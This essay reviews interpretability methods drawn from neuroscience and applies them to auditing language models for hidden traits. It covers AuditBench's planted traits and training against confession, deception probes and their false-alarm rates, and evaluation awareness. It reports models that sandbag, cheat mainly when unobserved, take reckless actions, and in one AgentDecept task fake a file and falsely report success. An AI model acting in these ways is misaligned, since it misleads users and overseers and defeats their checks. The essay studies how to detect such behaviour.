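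A lesioned region may have contributed to a behavior even if the behavior later recovers. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* describes permanently muting many inhibitory neurons in a songbird's premotor circuit. The song was severely disrupted for 30 to 90 days, then became very similar to the original, although some of the circuit's activity stayed abnormal. The muted neurons probably contributed to the original song, and the rest of the circuit then adjusted to their loss. The ten-day gap in the rat experiment also left time for some adjustment, but the rat had no practice in that time, so it probably didn't relearn the task with another circuit.

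### Backups in brains and models

Silencing can also make a region look less important than it is. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2016 experiment on mice that had to plan a movement and wait before making it. During the wait, activity in both halves of the premotor cortex predicted the movement. When the experimenters briefly silenced one half, this displaced its activity, but the activity quickly returned to its normal pattern. When they silenced both halves, the activity did not recover by the end of the wait. Each half could also maintain the plan alone after the experimenters cut the fibres between them.

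The other half had restored the lost information, but someone who recorded only the silenced half might have concluded that it contained an attractor. Llama could have recovered in the same way when Fernando and Guitchounts displaced its activations. If they displaced only the last token's activation, attention could have restored it from the earlier tokens. Displacing the activations of all the tokens would correspond to silencing both hemispheres, and blocking attention to the earlier tokens would correspond to cutting the fibres.

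Language models also compensate for missing components within a single run. A 2024 study by Rushing and Nanda, cited by Hu and colleagues, found that later components partly make up for an ablated attention head, by an amount that varies between inputs. Researchers call this self-repair, but it does not require a dedicated repair mechanism. Some of it can come from the step that rescales the final vector before the model computes its scores. Suppose this vector has a component of 4 towards the right answer and 3 in other directions, so its length is 5 and the rescaled score is 4/5 = 0.8. If the length stayed at 5, removing a head that contributed 2 of the 4 would lower the score to 2/5 = 0.4. But the removal also shortens the vector to about 3.6, so the rescaled score is about 0.55. Rescaling alone therefore offsets almost 40% of the expected drop.

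A researcher can measure this compensation by ablating the head twice, once normally and once with all later components and the rescaling factor fixed at their original values. The difference between the two effects is the compensation. Neuroscientists can't freeze the rest of a brain, but they can damage two areas that may back each other up. *Methods matter* reports that monkeys soon recover their eye movements after losing either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus, but have lasting deficits after losing both. This approach is difficult in a language model with thousands of components because there are millions of pairs to test.

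### Activity outside its natural range

Stimulating either of those two areas also makes the eyes move. This shows that each area can produce eye movements, but Ölveczky warns that a circuit may be able to perform a function without normally performing it. Steering has the same limitation. Suppose a unit in a later layer becomes active only when activity along some direction exceeds 10, but this activity stays between 0 and 4 on ordinary text. Adding 12 along the direction switches the unit on and may change the model's answer dramatically, but without steering the unit stays off and plays no part in the answer.

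Activation patching seems safer because it uses activations that the model produced itself. But if a researcher patches only part of an activation, the combination may be one that never occurs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can create an illusion. In a simple version, a network has an input x of 1 or −1 and three internal units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

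y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals x, and only h₃ carries x to the output. The first unit also varies with x but has no effect on the output. The second unit could affect the output but is always zero.

A researcher now runs the network with x = 1, which gives the state (1, 0, 1), and patches only the direction (1, 1, 0) with its value from a run with x = −1. This replaces the state's component along that direction, (½, ½, 0), with (−½, −½, 0). The patched state is therefore (0, −1, 1), and the output is −2 + 1 = −1. The patch completely reverses the answer, which could mislead the researcher into concluding that the network stores x along (1, 1, 0) and uses it from there. Patching either of the first two units alone has no effect. The combined patch works only because it uses the change in the unused unit to push the silent unit to a value that never occurs naturally.

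Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disputed the diagnosis in a published reply, arguing that explanations most researchers would consider correct can also count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They also argued that the illusions found in real models came from how the directions were trained and evaluated. The disagreement matters most for methods such as distributed alignment search, which can find routes the model doesn't use as well as ones it does. Either way, a researcher can check whether each part of a patched activation stays within the values it takes on ordinary text. In the example, h₂ = −1 fails this check.

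### Trajectories that monkeys could not reverse

An experimenter can avoid unnatural activity by asking the animal to produce the change itself. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University did this with a brain-computer interface, which moves a cursor on a screen according to the activity of a monkey's motor cortex. They first found the sequences that the activity naturally followed, then challenged the monkeys to produce other sequences, including the natural ones in reverse.

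The monkeys could not violate the natural sequence of neural activity, even with visual feedback on how to do so and a reward for succeeding, Pecchia reports in *The One-Way Paths of Neural Population Activity*. Extended practice did not help either, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Neural Population Activity is a One-Way Highway* (2025).

The monkeys' failure to change the order of the activity is stronger evidence for dynamics than rotations in a recording. If the activity followed the movement a monkey intended, the monkey should have been able to change the order by intending something else. The monkeys could also have failed because they didn't understand the task, but the feedback and rewards make this less likely. As with the rotations, a loop through other brain areas could still produce the order. Yin and Andersen (2025) consider it an open question whether the dynamics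 of natural movement govern the motor cortex while an animal controls such an interface. The constraint may not be permanent. Byron Yu, one of the researchers, describes the sequences as obligatory over one to two hours, and Orsborn (2025), in *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, likewise concludes that they cannot change rapidly.

No published experiment on language models appears to be a close equivalent. An experiment could come closer by keeping the weights fixed and using an optimiser to search for input text that drives the activations through a natural sequence of states in reverse. The sequence would have to run across tokens, because the rule that takes one state to the next changes from layer to layer. Writing the reversed sequence directly into the activations would not test the mechanism, because it would bypass the weights that are supposed to impose the order.

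If the search failed, the model might constrain the order, or the optimiser might be too weak. To distinguish these, the researcher would need control targets, such as unfamiliar sequences that match the reversed ones in length and smoothness but do not reverse a natural sequence. If the optimiser reached these but not the reversed sequences, the result would resemble the monkeys' failure. Fine-tuning the model towards the reversed sequence would then correspond to practice over a longer period.

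### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues classify evidence with Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which has three rungs. They illustrate it with a model's refusal of harmful requests.

| Rung | Finding | What it does not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Activations at a layer predict refusal | That the layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses the tested prompts | That this is the only mechanism, or that the effect extends to new prompts |
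| Counterfactual | On one prompt where the model complied, a particular change would have made it refuse | That the same change works on other prompts |

A survey of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers found that the wording of about half could suggest a stronger causal claim than the evidence supports. That share depends on how the survey ranked verbs. Researchers who write that a layer "encodes" a concept may mean only that a probe can read the concept from that layer, but the survey treats "encodes" as a possible counterfactual claim.

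For a single prompt, Joshi and colleagues seem too pessimistic in considering counterfactual claims exceptionally difficult to support. A researcher can run the same prompt twice, changing one activation the second time and keeping any random choices the same, whereas a doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. The harder questions are which later components to hold fixed, as in the measurement of self-repair, and whether the result applies to other prompts.

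The ladder also wouldn't have prevented the mistake about songbirds. "Silencing Nif disrupts song" is a true claim on the second rung, and the mistake lies in what it suggests about Nif's role. Hu and colleagues address this gap with five principles:

| Principle | Example |
|---|---|
| Treat the choice of neurons, features or circuits as a hypothesis | Task variables remained decodable from the prefrontal cortex after researchers excluded the selective neurons |
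| Separate information that is present from information that is used | Phrase boundaries in BERT |
| Separate having an effect from having a particular role | Nif in songbirds |
| Work out how the parts depend on one another | The two halves of the mouse premotor cortex |
| Look for what stays the same across conditions | SAE features that differ between runs but span similar subspaces |

Results depend on how researchers measure them. For example, the effect of an activation patch can change with the choice of the prompt paired with the original and the score used to compare answers.

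Vilas and colleagues describe work that located components carrying factual information in a GPT model, but changing those components did not reliably edit the facts. Hu and colleagues propose that researchers state in advance what operation a component performs, where an intervention's effect should appear, and which quantities should stay the same. For example, if an attention head copies a city's name, patching in another city should change the name in the answer but not the grammar. If the grammar changes too, the component matters, but the researcher has described its role wrongly.

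## Using population methods to audit a language model

The researchers in the experiments above already knew which behaviour they wanted to explain. In an alignment audit, an investigator has to find out whether a model has a hidden goal or another trait its developers did not want, usually without knowing what to look for.

The methods an investigator can use depend on their access to the model. With black-box access, the investigator sends text to the model and reads its replies. White-box access adds the activations and weights, so the investigator can also use probes, SAEs and steering. These methods can help the investigator choose which questions to ask. They may also detect something the model never writes, such as an internal representation that the conversation may be a test.

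An audit finding is a claim about what the model does, for example that it favours one country's interests when it discusses policy. An active feature is therefore only a lead, and the investigator still has to show that the behaviour occurs on new prompts and is more common than in a similar model without the suspected trait.

### Models with planted traits

Researchers can test audit methods by planting a trait in a model and asking people who don't know the trait to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two such exercises. In one, Marks and colleagues (2025) had trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring of its answers and to conceal this objective. Three of four teams found it. In the other, black-box access was not enough to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests. But four teams are too few to compare methods,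 and a team can't repeat an exercise once it knows the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden traits. Some versions flatter every user, while others give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treat everyone else normally. They planted each trait in two ways, by training on example conversations or on invented documents that describe the trait. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate evasive replies or by using a method that also penalises confessions.

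The investigator could chat with the model and, in most runs, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the investigator had to list ten guesses about the hidden trait. An audit counted as successful if another language model judged any of the ten guesses correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that found the trait |
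|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion without a chat format, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not need activations. The five white-box tools (two kinds of steering, SAEs and two ways of translating activations into words) helped most on models that had learned the trait from documents and had only imitated evasive replies, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with the penalty for confessing, they lowered the rate by between three and four percentage points.

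Steering towards honesty made the audits worse because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads. SAEs did help with one trait, a scepticism about AI regulation that appears when the model discusses specific laws. In one group of models, the investigator found this trait in 1 of 16 audits by chatting and in 8 of 16 with SAE features, some of which concerned regulation. But with either of two black-box tools, the investigator found it in 15 of 16.

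The tools in the table differ in their prompts as well as in whether they read activations or talk to the model. A helper model wrote many varied prompts for the three black-box tools, which scored about 35% without it, no better than ordinary chat. The SAE tool read activations from 50 generic prompts, which may never activate a trait that depends on the user's employer. No white-box tool helped to find the models that favour Anthropic researchers. A fairer test would also read activations on the helper's prompts.

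The success rates also leave out false accusations. Nine of the ten guesses can be wrong without lowering the score. All 56 models have a hidden trait, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an investigator would report one in a normal model.

### Linear probes for deception

An auditor who suspects deception can train a probe to detect it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained one on simple factual statements, each presented as the model's own reply, once after a prompt to pretend to be an honest person and once after a prompt to pretend to be a deceptive one. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that this probe reached an AUROC above 0.96 on tests that included sandbagging and concealing insider trading.

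A probe with an AUROC of 0.96 can still make many errors, because AUROC is not an error rate. If the probe's scores on honest and deceptive answers follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread, it catches about 56% of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The percentage could be higher or lower with real scores, so an auditor needs the detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate.

Natarajan and colleagues tested probes of this type on ten sets of answers from Gemma 2 9B. They also trained probes with 57 other pairs of prompts, some describing particular kinds of deception such as bluffing or concealment.

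| Pair of prompts used for training | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original pair | 0.689 |
| One pair for all ten data sets, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best pair describing a kind of deception, chosen for each data set | 0.797 |

By the same Gaussian estimate, a probe with an AUROC of 0.721 would catch about 7% of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The last row overstates performance because Natarajan and colleagues chose each pair using the same data they used to score it. They present it as a ceiling, and their experiments on synthetic data suggest that matched probes often do better even when chosen in advance. They recommend that organisations decide which kind of deception worries them and train a probe for it.

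The choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' scores, compared with less than 3% for the choice of layer. This fits the four-cell example, where such a contrast identified the instruction. The two halves of the training data differ only in the prompt, so a probe could equally have learned to detect an intention to deceive, as Natarajan and colleagues think, or to recognise a model playing a part. Earlier work they cite found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play. On one data set, where models contradict facts they know, the original pair scored 0.374, worse than guessing.

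A perfect score can be just as hard to interpret. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on honest answers and lies about 12 facts in one subject, then tested it on two other subjects. It reports an AUROC of 1.000 for every combination of geography, science and history, but warns that the probe may have learned the template that produced the lies. Testing on other subjects doesn't check for this, because the template stays the same.

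### Which answers are deceptive?

A researcher needs reliably labelled answers to measure a probe's error rates. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks them for the most dangerous case, strategic deception, in which a model tries to make someone believe something false to achieve a goal. They describe several behaviours that look like strategic deception but may not be.

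A model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice may only have learned a reflex. In a test where a secret agent has to hide a security breach from the President, Gemini 2.5 Pro lied but also narrated its own posture and tone of voice, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write prompts like those in this test, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. When they told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They think the prompt may have changed what the model believed, in which case its false answer was sincere.

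Smith and colleagues suggest varying what the model believes and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly. For example, a model trying to mislead a user has less reason to lie once the user clearly knows the truth, but a model that says false things by reflex would continue. They consider a written chain of thought good evidence when it states an intention to deceive. However, a detector tested only on such cases may have learned to recognise the written admission, and could miss a model that doesn't write down its plan.

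In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) compare a model's reports with a record of what it did, which avoids questions of intent. They gave models everyday tasks in simulated apps, under pressures such as a faulty tool or a threat to the model's future use. In one task, the model had to forward a return label that turned out to be unreadable. One model told the user so. Another wrote a text file with the same name, sent that, and, though nobody had told it to lie, reported that it had sent the printable label.

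These examples are more realistic than instructed lies, but Zhang and colleagues trained their probes on the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, after replaying the transcripts through it. Those activations can reflect a contradiction between a report and an earlier error message. They can't reveal what the original model represented but didn't write, which is the main thing an auditor reads activations to find.

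They also scored each transcript by its highest-scoring token, which makes false alarms more likely in long transcripts. If one token in 10,000 from honest transcripts exceeds the threshold, and the tokens are independent, about 10% of honest transcripts with 1,000 tokens will set off a false alarm. An auditor therefore has to choose the threshold using whole transcripts of realistic length.

Models may also detect when they are being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to distinguish tests from ordinary use, and found that models may recognise many prompts in existing deception data sets as tests. A deception probe trained by comparing such prompts with ordinary conversations could therefore be partly detecting tests rather than deception.

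### Rotation when a model lies

In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) studied changes across layers instead of a single layer. They gave Llama 3.1 8B true and false statements and instructed it to answer either honestly or falsely. For each instruction and layer, they subtracted the mean activation for false statements from the mean for true ones. In early layers, the directions for the two instructions were nearly parallel. From about layer 9 they diverged, becoming perpendicular and then almost opposite. Yang and colleagues measured this divergence in the full residual stream, so it was not an artifact of PCA.

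The same thing happened with 156 instructions to lie, and when the model had to agree with a user's wrong opinion. As a control, Yang and colleagues used questions that the model reliably got wrong without any instruction. There the true and false cases were less clearly separated and lay along a curve, so a single direction no longer described them well. In a second control, which involved no lying, the model had to say whether an object was to the left or right from another person's point of view. The left–right direction turned in the same way.

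Yang and colleagues conclude that the model first retrieves the fact and then transforms it. But two fixed directions are enough to produce the pattern. Suppose that direction t carries whether the statement is true, with strength a, and a perpendicular direction s carries the answer the model is about to give, with strength b. Under the honest instruction, a true statement leads to the answer "true", so the measured direction is at + bs. Under the instruction to lie, it leads to the answer "false", and the direction is at − bs. The cosine between them is

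(a² − b²) / (a² + b²)

| Layer | a | b | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Middle | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Late | 2 | 6 | −0.8 |

The directions for the fact (t) and the answer (s) stay fixed, while the answer signal grows relative to the fact signal, as it must for the model to produce the answer at the end. The same would happen in any task where the model represents a fact and has to report the opposite, including the left–right task. In the control with wrong answers, the model probably doesn't represent the fact, so the signal along t is weak or missing. dPCA could separate the two directions by treating truth as one variable and the answer as the interaction between truth and instruction.

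To look for a cause, Yang and colleagues copied the average output of selected attention heads from lying runs into honest runs. A few heads in the middle layers shifted the answer, and the rotation grew with the shift, while randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. They say this suggests a common cause but doesn't establish that the rotation affects behaviour. Two fixed directions would produce the same result, because any heads that reverse the answer also reverse s.

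Yang and colleagues also trained a classifier to use an answer's path through the layers to label it as an honest answer, a successful lie or a failed attempt to lie, where the model told the truth despite instructions to lie. The classifier was right in 90% of cases, and in 77% when tested on instructions that were not in its training data. They then gave the model roles with an incentive to mislead, such as a salesperson on commission, without telling it to lie. A classifier trained on instructed lies was right in 68% of these cases.

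Chance is 33%, but this is easy to beat because, in the experiments with instructed lies, all the honest answers came after the same fixed prompt. A classifier that recognised the honest control condition perfectly and guessed between the other two classes would be right in 67% of cases if the three classes were equally common. An auditor needs to know how well the classifier separates lies from truthful answers given under the same incentive, and the overall accuracy doesn't show this.

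### Internal evidence in system cards

Developers publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities and the results of safety tests. Anthropic's cards include evidence from activations, especially about a model's awareness of being tested. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, Anthropic used SAE features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking to flag transcripts from training. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic also searched the activations for awareness of tests that the model's output did not mention, then suppressed that awareness to see whether behaviour changed.

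Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals. The card uses interpretability to argue that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. This argument is a reverse inference, and its strength depends on how often the same internal signs appear during harmless actions.

The November 2026 card for Mythos 5.2 includes a measure of the model's awareness of tests. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that internal signs of awareness appear to have shaped a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

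The post objects that the card barely estimates how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. That is a serious gap, because a judge who reads that a state "shaped" a choice has not tested whether it did. It would also help to know what share of transcripts from ordinary use score 6 or more. If 30% did, most of the 43% might have little to do with tests.

A simple behavioural experiment gives some idea of the effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat, and in some runs added a line saying that the environment measured the behaviour of AI agents. The model cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The experiment used only one environment and took a few days, and the line may have hinted at what the user wanted. Still, it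 measured a change in behaviour, which a score based on activations alone can't do.

OpenAI has relied heavily on the written chain of thought. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on cases where the model reasons in its chain of thought about how graders will score it. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found signs that Astra was aware of being tested in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort. This figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 43%, which comes from different tests and a different scoring method. But OpenAI also says in its safety overview that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write incriminating things in its chain of thought, and that it can sandbag without detection when testers push it to evade monitoring. A reliable reading of the activations would be more useful to an auditor when the text reveals less.

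In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) proposed 16 behavioural tests of whether a model can evade oversight and reason about its own situation. They argue that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming. This argument doesn't require access to the model's activations, but it no longer applies once a model passes the tests.

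None of this evidence is decisive. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses the alignment assessment as only one of several arguments that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely. One of the limitations it lists is that awareness of tests may be more common than the company believes.

### Which population methods could help an auditor?

The most useful thing an auditor could take from dPCA is the design of the data. Suppose a data set varies four things independently: whether the answer is false, whether the topic is dishonesty, whether the scene is fictional, and whether the prompt asks for a lie. That makes 16 conditions, or 1,600 prompts at 100 per condition. If a probe is trained on all of them with equal weight, detecting fiction, the topic or the instruction does little to improve its accuracy. These three probably account for many of the false alarms described above.

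Tasks like those in *AgentDecept* can supply some of the lies that nobody asked for, and each task has a pressure-free version for comparison. But Claude Opus 5 produced no clearly deceptive reports on those tasks, so the auditor would have no examples from it for this condition. The auditor could still train the probe on the other conditions, perhaps with examples from a less honest model, but could not measure how many of Opus 5's own lies the probe would miss.

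A balanced design can also show that there is no signal for a linear probe to find. Whether an answer is a lie is another exclusive-or, because it depends on whether the answer matches what the model represents as true. A linear probe can therefore detect lies only if the model has a separate signal for the mismatch, which it may not have.

Trajectory models could in principle show an auditor when a long chain of thought moves into a different regime. The switching model Carson and Reisizadeh fitted predicted whether a model would end up endorsing a false claim, and Harrasse and colleagues used regimes to drop unpromising answers early. Neither study looked for a planted trait. A direct test would take a model that pursues a hidden goal only in some situations and check whether the regime changes before anything suspicious appears in the text. The switching model would also have to outperform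 an ordinary probe applied to each sentence, since it is much harder to fit and explain.

Rotation is the least promising of these methods for auditing. Yang and colleagues did not test it on a model with a hidden trait. Rotation also appears when a model honestly describes another person's view. Because it is a property of averages, an auditor would need many statements with known truth values and couldn't use it to check a single suspicious answer.

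Their results do suggest a simpler audit. If the model represents the fact in its middle layers before it computes a false answer, an auditor could read the fact there with a probe and compare it with the model's answer. The probe would have to be extremely accurate, though. If it misreads 5% of statements, it will flag 5% of honest answers, which is far too many when lies are rare.

### What an auditor should report

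Suppose an auditor runs a deception detector on 10,000 answers and it flags 40. In earlier tests, the detector flagged 0.1% of honest answers and 60% of deceptive ones. About 10 of the 40 are probably false alarms. The other 30 would be 60% of the deceptive answers, which suggests there are about 50 deceptive answers in all, or one in 200. The auditor can report this base rate with the detector's error rates, and check it by reading the 40 answers.

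The estimate depends on the false-alarm rate staying the same in the new setting. If the detector flagged 0.4% of honest answers there, 40 alarms would be the expected number for an honest model. The auditor should therefore report error rates from settings not used to train the detector. Further training of the model can change the internal activity that detectors measure, so error rates from one version may not hold for the next.

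The report should also name the null model and give its score. For a deception probe, the null model could be a classifier that uses only the text. If it flags the same 40 answers as the probe, the activations have added nothing beyond the text, although the answers may still be deceptive.

Finally, the auditor should intervene on the activations and predict the result beforehand. If a model behaves well only because it recognises tests, suppressing the direction for test awareness should make it cheat more often in a test, but suppressing a random direction with an equally large change to the activations should not. If suppressing the test-awareness direction undid most of the drop in Fable 5.2's cheating while the line about measurement stayed in the prompt, the activations and the behaviour would support the same explanation.
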